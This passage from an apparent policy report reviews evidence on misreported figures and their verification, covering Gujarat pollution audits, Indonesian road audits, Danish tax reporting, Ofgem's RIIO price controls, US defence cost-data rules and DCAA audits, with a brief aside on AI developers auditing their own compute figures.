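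Laboratory experimenters know the true cost, so they can subtract it from the request to calculate slack, which a regulator can never observe directly. But a participant, typically a student, decides alone and for small sums, whereas many people handle a company's request and many benefit from it. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) tested part of this difference and found that managers reported less honestly when other employees, who had no part in the report, shared the benefit of the slack. The researchers had predicted this because a lie that helps colleagues is easier to justify. If the same is true in companies, experiments with lone managers overstate how honest a company's request will be.

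### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must file a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator, but the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

As safeguards, the rules limit an audit team to 15 plants a year and an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, and they let the regulator withdraw an auditor's licence for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review was mostly a formality.

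Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Nothing changed for the 240 plants in the control group. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
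- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements, or back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

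Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some control plants without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports under each system with a second team's findings.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the trial | 240 | 233 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | about 5% |
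| Auditors' average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | about 0.09 standard deviations |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of readings, and one plant supplies several readings. An understatement of 0.30 standard deviations is large. For one common measure of water pollution, it would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

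Unlike the auditors' readings, the back-checks did not cluster just below the limit. They would have if plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level that most plants already met. At control plants, 59% of back-checks for particulates were over the limit, compared with 7% of auditors' readings. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, as would happen if auditors wrote down a number just below the limit without measuring.

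Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it had been assigned to the plant than when the plant had hired it. This makes it unlikely that the trial simply attracted more honest auditors. When Duflo and colleagues compare these firms' readings with the back-checks, the estimated improvement is 0.15 standard deviations, but there are too few matched readings to rule out chance.

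We cannot tell from the trial which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant received the same package. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time. The changes also seem to depend on each other. A better-paid auditor could still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and an auditor who expected occasional back-checks would still gain from a reputation for leniency if auditors were not randomly assigned. The trial is therefore good evidence against letting the audited party select and pay its own auditor, but not evidence that changing the source of the fee would be enough. An AI developer that hired the auditor of its own compute figures would create the same conflict of interest.

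Some false reporting continued in the treatment group, as shown by the 39% of particulate readings that fell just below the limit. Plants could also still skip the audit in practice. About 30% of treated plants submitted none in each year, a share the new system did not significantly change. The back-check sample was not fully random, because the researchers favoured control plants whose auditors also worked in the treatment group, so 28.8% may not be the exact rate for the whole market.

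In a separate survey six months after the last audits, treated plants polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than control plants. The difference came almost entirely from water pollution, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

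The regulator's penalties may explain why the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% where the plant was over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an accurate report, and better reporting changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on it.

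Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's gross cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, under strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. They warn that the results might weaken in the long run, for instance if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Measuring what a road cost

Spending is harder to remeasure than pollution. A receipt for 150 cubic metres of rock may look genuine even if the supplier delivered only 100. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java that had received government grants to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. The average project cost about $8,900. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers and had to account for every rupiah, so any stolen money had to appear in the accounts as a false expense.

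After each road was finished, engineers dug ten holes in it, each 40 centimetres square, at random points. They measured how much sand, rock and gravel each hole contained, then multiplied by the road's length and width to estimate the total. Some material is lost even when nobody steals any, because sand blows off lorries and gravel slips between the rocks. To allow for this, Olken had four short test roads built, and his team measured the materials before and after construction. The test roads had taken 1.2 cubic metres of rock for every cubic metre the engineers could find afterwards, and 1.75 cubic metres of gravel for every cubic metre found.

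If the holes imply that a road contains 100 cubic metres of rock, it probably took about 120 to build. If the village reported buying 150, Olken's measure of missing rock is 22%, the difference between the logarithms of 150 and 120. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and recent buyers outside the village and used the median. They estimated wages by interviewing workers. Olken used the same calculation for every village, so the difference between groups of villages is more certain than the absolute level of missing spending, which depends on the test roads.

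Normally a village had a 4% chance of a visit from the government's audit agency. Before construction began, 283 of the villages learned that auditors would definitely come and read out their findings at a public meeting. Missing spending on the roads averaged 19.2% in these villages and 27.7% in the others. Olken concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Most of his estimates are similar, but one, which in effect drops about a quarter of the groups of subdistricts, is only 4.8 points and could be due to chance.

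The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, because the engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had already had an audit visit did no better than those still waiting for one. The estimates also suggest that audited villages spent more on their roads rather than just keeping tidier accounts, although this comparison is not statistically conclusive.

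The prices village officials reported were almost exactly right, even where they did not expect an audit. All the missing money came from inflated quantities. Quantities are harder to check than prices, because an auditor can check the price of gravel with a phone call but has to dig up the road to measure how much is there.

Even when an audit was certain, 19% of the money still went missing, probably because audits rarely produced enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but most findings concerned procedure, such as incomplete ledgers or missing tender documents. The audit-and-penalty calculation from the previous section depends on the chance of both detection and punishment, which stayed well below 100%. The threat of punishment by voters may have partly made up for this. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about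 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

Audits also changed the form of favouritism. Project officials' relatives got more of the jobs in audited villages, and the auditors did not examine family ties. Officials may have been replacing one private benefit with another, but they may also have wanted workers they could trust to build a road that would pass inspection.

Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. In some villages his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, and missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not fall. Workers had a personal reason to ask about wages, whereas any one villager would gain little from asking about gravel. The overall effect was small because materials made up most of the spending.

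In other villages, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Missing spending on roads fell by five to nine points when schools distributed the forms, although some of these estimates could be due to chance, and did not fall measurably when neighbourhood heads distributed them. Comments on the forms the heads handed out were also more favourable, even though more money was missing in those villages. The heads had apparently given the forms to their supporters. As with the auditors in Gujarat, the check was much less effective when people close to the project chose who would carry it out.

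Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) built on this experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and took a more favourable view of villagers as monitors. They found that invitations and comment forms greatly reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but had no effect where an audit was also due. If they are right, villagers may watch less closely when they know a professional is coming, and an audit will reduce missing spending by less than eight points where residents are already watching closely.

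Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might bring most of the benefit at much lower cost, but he did not test those rates. The study also covered only one round of projects, so it could not show whether villages would learn to bribe the auditors after a few encounters.

### Income that someone else also reports

Audits are expensive because someone has to reconstruct the facts. A tax authority can avoid much of this work if a second party routinely reports the same figure, as an employer does for wages or a bank does for interest. A taxpayer who wants to cheat then has to persuade the second party to lie as well.

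In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish income tax filers. In the first year, they thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits measured how much people cheat, and the letters tested how people respond when detection seems more likely.

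The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* gives an evasion rate among Danish taxpayers of 0.3% on income that third parties also reported and 37% on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income. If both rates are shares of the income in their category, evasion was only about 2% of income overall, and 87% of it came from the 5% of income that nobody else reported. A regulator that looked only at the overall rate would miss the high rate of evasion on self-reported income.

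*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the low total mainly to the difficulty of cheating rather than to moral reluctance. This is compatible with the laboratory findings, even though managers there gave up money that they could have taken without risk. Taxpayers still declared most of the income that only they reported, and the experiment can't show how much of this was due to conscience and how much to fear of an audit. Fear certainly accounted for some of it, since Kleven and colleagues found in their 2010 working paper that people declared substantially more self-reported income after being audited. The letters also raised it, and raised it more when they stated a higher probability of an audit.

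The comparison between 0.3% and 37% is weaker evidence than these responses, because nobody assigned types of income at random. People who run their own businesses, and so report much of their income themselves, may differ from employees in their attitude to tax and may have more trouble calculating what they owe. The figures also include only the evasion that the audits found, so they may omit cash wages that both employer and worker concealed. Still, these objections cannot easily explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

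The second reporter also needs a reason to be accurate. An employer that understates wages usually increases its own taxable profit, so its interests conflict with the employee's. A supplier in Java who shared the proceeds of a false receipt had no such conflict. A second record from a subsidiary, or from a contractor that depends on the company for work, may therefore do little to verify the company's own figures.

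### Large companies and forecasts

The plants in Gujarat each had reported capital of less than 100 million rupees, or about $2m. A large company can gain far more from a false figure, so it can afford a larger bribe or a more elaborate deception. It can also dispute the method behind a second measurement or challenge the regulator in court. Even Gujarat's industry had sued to abolish the audit requirement, though it lost. But a large company also keeps more records and employs more people who might expose a lie. The trials are therefore a better guide to which arrangements produce false reports than to how much a reform would change a large company's figures.

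All three field trials also checked things that had already happened, whereas a second team checking a forecast has nothing to measure. A regulator could commission a second forecast, but a gap between the two might reflect honest disagreement. If the regulator then copied the Gujarat bonus and paid reviewers for agreeing with the second forecaster, the reviewers would earn the most by guessing what that forecaster was likely to say.

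An independently assigned reviewer can still check the evidence behind a forecast, such as past invoices, the condition of existing equipment and the amount of work completed in earlier years. The Indonesian results suggest checking quantities first. Ofgem can compare the price of a metre of new gas pipe across several companies, but each company knows much more than Ofgem about how many metres it needs to replace.

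## Utility price controls: company forecasts against actual spending

Ofgem collects figures for both forecast and actual spending from Britain's energy network companies, so it can compare the two. It sets each company a price control, which fixes for several years how much the company may recover from customers and what service it must provide. Since 2013 these controls have followed a framework called RIIO (Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs). In the first round, RIIO-1, each control lasted eight years. The controls began in 2013 for gas distribution and for transmission (the long-distance lines and pipes), and in 2015 for local electricity distribution.

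### From business plan to close-out

In the second round, RIIO-2, gas and transmission companies filed their business plans in December 2019. Each plan set out the work the company proposed and the total cost of that work, with running costs and investment counted together. Ofgem (2020) published draft decisions the following July and final decisions in December 2020, and the controls began in April 2021.

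After receiving the plans, Ofgem estimates what the work should cost. *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), which the consultancy CEPA wrote for Ofgem, describes the method for electricity distributors in RIIO-1. Two statistical models compared total spending across companies, and each counted for a quarter of the benchmark. The other half came from more than 40 models of individual activities. All the models used the companies' own figures, including forecasts. Electricity transmission has only three companies, so Ofgem assessed their projects one by one and relied more on what each company told it.

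In RIIO-1, Ofgem set allowances by giving its own benchmark a weight of 75% and the company's forecast a weight of 25%. Companies then reported their spending every year, and Ofgem adjusted their revenues using the sharing rate. A gas distributor that underspent kept about 63% of the saving, while about 30% went to customers and the rest to tax.

The last step is close-out, when Ofgem checks what the company delivered for the money. A RIIO-1 company that replaced less worn-out equipment than it promised, and couldn't justify the shortfall, would get no new funding to catch up. It could also lose up to 2.5% of the cost it had avoided. Without this rule, a company could underspend by postponing work and then charge customers for it again in the next period.

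### The menu and the fast track

Ofgem introduced its menu, the Information Quality Incentive, in the mid-2000s for electricity distributors' investment, and by RIIO-1 it covered all of a network's controllable spending. As the earlier derivation showed, such a menu pays a company most when its forecast matches its actual spending.

Under the menu, each company's score was its forecast as a percentage of Ofgem's benchmark. The median score for electricity distributors' first plans fell from 112.4 in the previous control to 104.7 in RIIO-1. CEPA notes that Ofgem had previously based the benchmark only on past costs and now included forecasts. This change probably lowered the scores, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the companies had become more realistic.

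RIIO-1 also introduced fast-tracking, in which Ofgem accepted a good plan early and spared the company a second round of scrutiny. Ofgem fast-tracked the two Scottish electricity transmission companies, despite material concerns about their first plans. In electricity distribution, it fast-tracked only Western Power Distribution, which ran four of the 14 local networks. No gas distributor qualified.

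Western Power received an upfront reward of 2.5% of its spending and a sharing rate of 70%, compared with 53% to 58% for the other distributors. Ofgem also allowed it a higher return for shareholders and spared it the cuts made to the other companies' plans. CEPA estimates that these terms, excluding the higher sharing rate, raised the group's revenue by about £510m over eight years.

The possible benefit of fast-tracking was much larger than its cost, but harder to attribute to it. CEPA counted £2,830m of reductions in the distributors' proposed spending and Ofgem's benchmark. Fast-tracking would have had to cause 24% of these reductions to cover its cost in higher spending allowances, and about 45% to lower customers' charges within the eight years. CEPA thought 24% was reasonable and 45% was near the upper end of what was plausible. However, £2,230m of the reductions came from the fall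 in the median score, so part of the apparent saving may be due to the change in the benchmark.

CEPA also recalculated the two statistical models without Western Power's forecasts, and the benchmark changed by only about £40m. The group therefore had little influence on this half of the benchmark, at least after its rivals had revised their plans. The test could not detect whether all the companies had inflated their forecasts.

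### The gaps halfway through RIIO-1

In September 2018 Ofgem compared the forecasts companies had filed for RIIO-1 with what they now expected to spend by the end of it. The labels on its chart, taken in the order of the legend, give the following excess of forecast over expected spending:

| Sector | All companies | Slow-tracked | Fast-tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas distribution | 22% | No separate figure | None |
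| Electricity transmission | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| Electricity distribution | 10% | 14% | 1% |
| Gas transmission | 3% | No separate figure | None |

Ofgem concluded that forecasts had been "systematically higher" than expected costs. It said that efficiency and better service might explain part of the difference, but that companies might also have filed forecasts above what they expected to spend.

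The chart's cost figures were partly forecasts. The companies had reported four years of actual spending in gas and transmission but only two in electricity distribution, and they had projected the rest. A company that feared a tighter allowance in the next price control had a reason to project high spending, which would make these gaps too small.

Using only the completed years would have overstated the underspend. CEPA found that electricity transmission companies had spent 25% less than their allowances on connecting new users and expanding capacity in those years. Much of that gap came from delays, and CEPA expected the underspend to shrink to 8% over the full eight years.

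Western Power expected to spend only 1% less than its forecast, the smallest gap in the table, even though its 70% sharing rate gave it the strongest reason to cut costs after filing. It may have already included its planned savings in the forecast, as fast-tracking was meant to encourage. But Western Power is a single group of companies, and Ofgem chose it for fast-tracking because its plan looked good.

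### Did the companies inflate their plans?

Gas distributors expected to underspend their allowances by about £2.1bn, including nearly £1.4bn for replacing old iron pipes. Before RIIO-1 began, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, had stopped requiring them to remove a set length of pipe. They could instead target the riskiest pipes and manage some others without digging them up. According to CEPA, Ofgem still based the allowances on the older, more expensive approach and included no way to revisit them.

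In electricity transmission, most of the expected £1.7bn underspend came from National Grid's budget for replacing ageing equipment. The company had changed its plans after learning more about the equipment's condition. Ofgem had not tied most of this money to specific results, so it could not easily tell whether the company had found a cheaper way to maintain the network or was just doing less. The Scottish companies' allowances included projects that depended on new wind farms and other generators. When those generators were late or cancelled, the unspent money counted as savings.

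Companies also gained because Ofgem had assumed that the costs of labour and materials would outpace general inflation by more than they did. CEPA estimates that over four years this raised shareholders' annual returns by 0.7 percentage points in gas distribution and 0.8 points at National Grid's electricity transmission business.

These explanations weaken the case for deliberate inflation, but they don't rule it out. A company that knew about the safety regulator's new policy, or doubted that a wind farm would be built, could keep quiet and let Ofgem set the allowance too high. CEPA also compares spending with the allowance, whereas Ofgem's chart uses the company's original request. An error in Ofgem's allowance can't explain why the company's own forecast was too high, unless both relied on the same outdated assumption.

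The evidence from electricity distribution is mixed. The trade magazine *Utility Week* (2019) reported that the University of Exeter's Energy Policy Group had accused distributors of using the menu to "game the system". But three of the 14 networks expected to overspend, and CEPA doubted that underspending was a systematic problem in the sector. UK Power Networks fits the accusation better than the sector as a whole. Its first plan was 13.7% above Ofgem's benchmark, and its networks later expected to gain about three times the sector average from underspending. However, the company told CEPA that it had carried out a major reorganisation, which could also explain this pattern.

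Companies can earn high profits without inflating their cost forecasts. Nearly half of the extra return that electricity distributors expected came from a bonus for reducing power cuts. Ofgem had set the bonus targets using data up to 2012/13, and several companies were already beating them when the price control began in 2015. The scheme paid distributors around £185m a year.

When CEPA asked companies what the longer controls had allowed them to do, they described savings. A gas distributor estimated that new contracts would save it about £50m over the period. One transmission company claimed £28m from its transformer programme, and another claimed £31m from combining three projects in one tender. Together these come to about £110m, or 3% of the £3.8bn that the two sectors expected to underspend. The total could be much higher because these were only examples, but CEPA did not verify the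 companies' figures.

### Why an underspend cannot separate slack from efficiency

Suppose two companies each forecast £1,000m and spend £850m. One expected to spend £850m all along, while the other expected to spend £1,000m and found £150m of savings after the price control began. Their published accounts could be identical, and with the same allowance and sharing rate they would receive the same reward.

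Comparing companies with different sharing rates doesn't show how much of the gap between forecast and spending comes from padding and how much from cost cutting. A higher rate gives a company more reason to pad its forecast before the price control and more reason to cut costs during it, and both widen the gap.

Records of quantities and prices can narrow the possible explanations. In the first four years of RIIO-1, gas distributors replaced about 2% less pipe than expected but spent about 20% less than allowed, so their cost per unit of work was roughly 18% below the allowance. Ofgem had assumed that input prices for this work would rise 0.6% a year faster than general inflation, but they fell 0.5% a year relative to it. By a rough calculation, if companies paid prices in line with the indices, this difference accounts for about three of the 18 percentage points.

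The remaining 15 points combine slack, better contracts, the change in safety policy and the choice of easier work. CEPA understood from Ofgem that some companies had first replaced narrower pipes, which cost less per kilometre. A breakdown of spending by pipe diameter would show how much this saved. The order of work also matters for the next allowance, because companies that do the cheap work first are left with more expensive work. CEPA therefore suggested that Ofgem base the next allowance on the mix of work it had originally assumed, so that customers would not pay for the expensive pipes twice.

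Knowing when a saving arose would help to separate slack from efficiency. A company that signed a cheaper contract before filing its plan knew about the saving and left it out, whereas a saving from a technique developed two years later is more likely to be genuine. An auditor could look for these dates in contracts, board papers and the internal budget from the time of filing. CEPA had none of this evidence. It worked mainly from data that companies had given Ofgem, and comparing their efficiency was outside its remit. It considered the general improvement in service a sign of efficiency, but said the gains were difficult to attribute to any single cause.

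### Why Ofgem dropped both tools

Ofgem (2018) ruled out early settlement, the central feature of fast-tracking, for transmission and gas distribution in RIIO-2. It left the option open for electricity distribution but later proposed removing it there too (Oxera, 2020). In its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), Ofgem also abandoned the menu for transmission and gas distribution. Its main reason was that the menu requires a benchmark independent of the companies' forecasts, which these sectors lacked. It also called the menu complex and often misunderstood.

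One network company said the menu had produced better results than having no incentive, while another said it had failed to reward efficient plans. Some respondents argued that the menu could have influenced forecasts more if Ofgem had shared the design earlier. Ofgem had not published the detailed design for gas and transmission before companies filed their RIIO-1 plans, so those companies could not have calculated how much an inflated forecast would cost them. Ofgem replied that publishing the design earlier would not have made its benchmark independent.

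CEPA lists two other conditions for the menu to work as intended. Companies must be neutral about risk, and the return Ofgem allows on their investment must equal what they pay for finance. A company that can raise money at 3% and earn 4% on its investments has a reason to spend more, whatever it forecast. RIIO-1 is therefore a poor test of the theory behind menus and better evidence of how hard it is for a regulator to meet the theory's conditions when most of its information comes from the companies.

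### What replaced them

For RIIO-2, Ofgem adopted a version of the blended sharing rate it had considered in 2018. Its working assumption in 2019 was a rate of 50% for "high-confidence" costs and 15% for the rest, so a company with 60% of its allowance in the high-confidence category would have a blended rate of 36%. To move a cost into that category, a company could supply evidence such as actual past spending, the result of a competitive tender or an outside benchmark.

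Network companies objected that the low rate applied to uncertain costs, where management attention might achieve the most. Ofgem accepted that low rates discourage savings and said there was "no exact science" for choosing the best one.

A separate Business Plan Incentive rewarded or penalised the plan itself, up to 2% of the allowance. Ofgem assessed each plan in four stages:

- A plan that lacked required information cost the company 0.5% of its allowance.
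- A company could earn a reward for offering customers additional value.
- If Ofgem removed poorly justified spending from the lower-confidence costs, the company paid a penalty of 10% of the amount removed.
- If a company's forecast for high-confidence costs was below Ofgem's benchmark and helped Ofgem set allowances, the company earned a share of the difference.

The 10% penalty is small compared with what a company can gain from slack. A company with a sharing rate of 36% that adds £10m of slack to its lower-confidence costs pays £1m if Ofgem removes the slack and keeps £3.6m if Ofgem misses it. Adding slack is therefore profitable on average unless Ofgem finds at least 78% of it, ignoring the slight fall in the sharing rate that the extra costs would cause.

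The reward for low forecasts is also modest. If the benchmark is £100m and the company expects to spend £90m, it can reveal this and receive £3.6m at once, or say nothing and earn the same £3.6m later by underspending. Revealing the saving may also slightly raise the company's sharing rate, but it shows Ofgem that the work can be done for less. Ofgem admits in a footnote that the statistical models behind its "independent benchmarks" may include the companies' own projections.

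Other changes reduced the effect of forecasting errors. RIIO-2 linked allowances to price indices, which would have removed much of what companies gained from input prices in RIIO-1. Return adjustment mechanisms automatically limited very high or very low returns, whatever their cause. Ofgem also planned automatic refunds for work that became unnecessary for reasons outside the company's control. In RIIO-1, a Scottish company received money to prepare for the closure of a nuclear power station. The station stayed open longer than expected, and Ofgem had to renegotiate what the company should deliver.

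### RIIO-3

The RIIO-3 decisions of December 2025, which included the cut to Northern Gas Networks' plan, covered gas and electricity transmission and gas distribution. According to Oxera's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025), Ofgem approved £43.3bn, or 85% of what companies had requested for their basic allowances. In RIIO-2 it had approved 84%. If companies expect a cut of about 15%, they could request 18% more than they need and still receive the full amount. But the cuts ranged from about 10% to 21%, so a company could not rely on a 15% cut, and the similar averages are not evidence that any company inflated its request.

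Ofgem kept the Business Plan Incentive but cut it from four stages to three. Six of the eight companies earned rewards. The effect on shareholders' annual return ranged from a loss to a gain of 0.118 percentage points, compared with a basic allowed return of about 6%. The three electricity transmission companies have far more to gain from a larger allowance than from a reward for a good plan. If they spend what they originally requested, each will lose 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points of return because Ofgem allowed less.

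Ofgem kept a single sharing rate of 50% for gas distribution and set a rate of 39% for gas transmission. Electricity transmission companies have a rate of 25% on the first 5% of any overspend or underspend, 10% on the part between 5% and 20%, and 5% beyond that. On an allowance of £1,000m, a company that overspends by £250m bears £30m of it. The falling rates limit the damage when a bad estimate causes a large gap between allowance and spending.

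In 2018, however, CEPA had warned that letting companies keep a smaller share of larger savings could encourage them to hide savings. In its example, a company with an allowance of £10m a year finds it can manage on £8m. It keeps 60% of the first 10% it saves and 20% of anything more, and each new allowance equals its most recent spending. The company does best by cutting to £9m in the first eight-year period, £8.1m in the second and £8m only in the third. In present value it earns £6.9m, compared with £4.8m if it made the full saving at once, and customers pay £211.6m instead of £202.9m. The rates in RIIO-3 are lower, but they also fall as savings grow. Any such effect will be hard to see before the companies file their next plans.

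### The records behind the comparison

Network companies send Ofgem a regulatory reporting pack every year that records their spending and completed work. The gas pipe calculation was possible because the packs showed both spending and the length of pipe replaced, and because Ofgem had stated in advance how much of each it expected.

Companies were hard to compare where they used their own definitions. Gas distributors had split pipe replacement costs between size categories inconsistently, so Ofgem had to model all sizes together. Electricity transmission companies each measured the condition of their equipment in their own way, which made it harder to judge how National Grid's underspend had affected the network. CEPA also found investment figures that disagreed within the same reporting pack.

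In an August 2018 open letter, Ofgem (2018) announced new financial reports with common accounting standards and methods for figures such as debt costs and tax. It reserved the right to demand audited accounts if the companies did not provide better information. Inconsistent forecasts were still a problem in RIIO-3. Oxera reports that gas distributors had made different assumptions about how much new pipe they would lay for each length of old pipe they abandoned. Ofgem replaced these with a common assumption and adjusted the workloads and costs, which changed how efficient the companies looked compared with one another.

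## Official reviews: defence contracts, regulatory budgets and emissions reports

Britain's gas networks report both what they spend and how much pipe they replace, so Ofgem can check one against the other. Some regimes go further and set out in law which records must support a party's figure and who must check them. Under such regimes, US defence contractors certify the cost data behind their prices, government departments estimate the cost of their own rules, and factories in the European Union (EU) calculate their emissions using a method that a regulator has approved.

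### Cost data in US defence contracts

The US Department of Defense often buys from the only company that makes what it needs. Without rival bids, the government's negotiator, the contracting officer, has little besides the company's own costs to judge a price by. Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act (TINA) in 1962 to give the officer the same facts as the company. The act is now officially called the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data Statute, but contractors still call it TINA. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.4* exempts contracts where competition has set the price.

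A company under this law must hand over its "cost or pricing data" and certify that, to the best of its knowledge, they are accurate, complete and current. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines these data as all the facts that a prudent buyer or seller would expect to affect the negotiation significantly, normally as of the day the two sides agree on a price. These facts include supplier quotations and records of hours worked. The certificate doesn't cover judgements, such as a prediction of how many hours the next job will take, but the company must disclose the facts behind them.

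Suppose a company is negotiating the price of 100 radars. Its timesheets show that the radars in one batch took 900 hours each, and its engineers predict 850 for the new ones. If the company discloses the timesheets, agrees to a price based on 850 hours and then takes only 750, it keeps the difference. But suppose a more recent batch had taken 800 hours per radar, and the company left those timesheets out. If the officer would have negotiated on the basis of 800 hours, the price is too high by 50 hours per radar. At $150 an hour plus 10% profit, the government can cut the price of the 100 radars by $825,000.

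A company can know when it signs whether its timesheets are complete, but nobody can know whether its prediction is accurate until the work is finished. If the government reclaimed money whenever a job cost less than predicted, the company would also have little reason to cut costs. Limiting the duty to facts avoids both problems, but a company can still disclose every timesheet and inflate its prediction. The officer can only study the same timesheets and argue for a lower number.

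Fact and judgement can also be hard to separate. A monthly cost report may combine hours already worked with an estimate of the hours needed to finish. The legal blog post *With Potential New TINA Audits on the Horizon* (Inside Government Contracts, 2020) discusses an appeals board decision about such mixed documents from a continuing programme.

Under the U.S. Code, a company that gave the government faulty data cannot argue that the government would have paid the same price anyway because it had no other supplier, or that the officer should have noticed the error. It can, however, argue that the government did not rely on the data. If the company also omitted facts that would have raised the price, it can subtract their effect from the price reduction, unless it knew that its certificate was false.

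A company that submits defective data repays the overpayment with interest, and if it did so knowingly, it also pays a penalty equal to the overpayment. By the earlier audit calculation, and ignoring interest, a penalty of this size deters cheating only if the government catches at least half of the cheats. The False Claims Act, a general law against defrauding the government, allows triple damages, which would lower the share it must catch to about a third.

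In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress exempted many smaller contracts by raising the threshold for certified data from $2.5m to $10m for contracts entered into after 30 June 2026. According to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026), changes to older contracts can still require a certificate at $2.5m, so both thresholds will be in use for years. Below the threshold, officers must still decide whether a price is reasonable and may ask the company for uncertified data.

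### What the defence auditors found

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks contractors' figures for the Department of Defense. It has about 4,000 employees, and roughly 130 of its 220 offices are on contractors' sites. The government pays the auditors, but they only advise the contracting officer, who decides whether to uphold each "exception" (a cost the auditors question).

DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025) gives results by type of audit:

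| What DCAA examined | Amount examined | Exceptions | Exceptions as a share | Share of settled exceptions upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals and other forecasts ("forward pricing") | $125.4bn | $9.3bn | 7.4% | 57.9% |
| Costs already incurred | $255.7bn | $0.8bn | 0.3% | 31.4% |
| Claims and terminated contracts | $57.2bn | $2.3bn | 4.0% | 45.4% |
| Accounting systems, cost standards and TINA | $161.5bn | $3.5bn | 2.2% | 53.2% |

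The last column covers exceptions that officers settled during the year, mostly from earlier audits. If officers uphold the new exceptions at the same rate, they will remove about 4.3% of the forecast costs that DCAA examined.

Auditors questioned a share of forecast costs about 25 times as large as the share of incurred costs they questioned. Several things exaggerate this difference. Contracting officers usually request the audits of proposals, perhaps choosing the ones that worry them. DCAA also cleared $62.6bn of incurred costs as low-risk, without a full audit. Contractors removed $4.2bn from their claims for incurred costs, either because they expected an audit or because an auditor had raised a question. Counting these deletions as errors would raise the share for incurred costs to about 2%, still far below the share for forecasts.

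An exception to a forecast is also weaker evidence of misreporting. An auditor who finds that an invoice is missing can show that the claim lacks support, but one who thinks 850 hours should be 800 is offering a different judgement. Officers upheld more of the exceptions to forecasts, perhaps because the auditors were right or because a lower number is easier to negotiate before the parties sign a contract.

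The pattern persisted in 2025, when DCAA reported exceptions of about $10bn on $174bn of forecast costs (5.7%) and about $1bn on $300bn of incurred costs. *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*, a consultant's summary (Reynolds, 2026), adds that officers upheld 42.6% of exceptions to incurred costs. Audits of forecasts saved $16.20 for every dollar spent on them, compared with $1.80 for audits of incurred costs.

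It is harder to tell how often companies break TINA itself, because DCAA groups these audits with reviews of accounting systems and cost standards. In 2024 about $3.3bn of that group's $3.5bn in exceptions was DCAA's estimate of the effect of faults in those systems and standards, so TINA audits can account for a few hundred million dollars at most. The low total could mean that companies rarely submit defective data, or that DCAA rarely looks for it.

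DCAA also has a stake in some of its own estimates. It reported savings of $5.1bn in 2024, or $7.20 for every dollar it spent, but $1.7bn of this was its own estimate of the effect of its systems and standards audits. Without that estimate, the return would be about $4.80 per dollar.

### Departments that cost their own rules

A regulatory budget limits the costs that new government rules may impose on businesses and the public. Each department estimates the cost of its own rules, and the total counts against the limit. A department therefore gains by understating the cost of a new rule and overstating the savings from a repeal.

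President Trump introduced such a budget in January 2017 with Executive Order 13771. Agencies had to identify two regulations to repeal for every new one, and the total additional cost of new rules that year, after savings from repeals, could not exceed zero. In later years each agency received its own cost allowance. President Biden revoked the order in 2021, and Trump revived the idea in January 2025 with Executive Order 14192. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) requires agencies to identify at least ten regulations to repeal for each new one. For fiscal year 2025, the total additional cost had to be "significantly less than zero".

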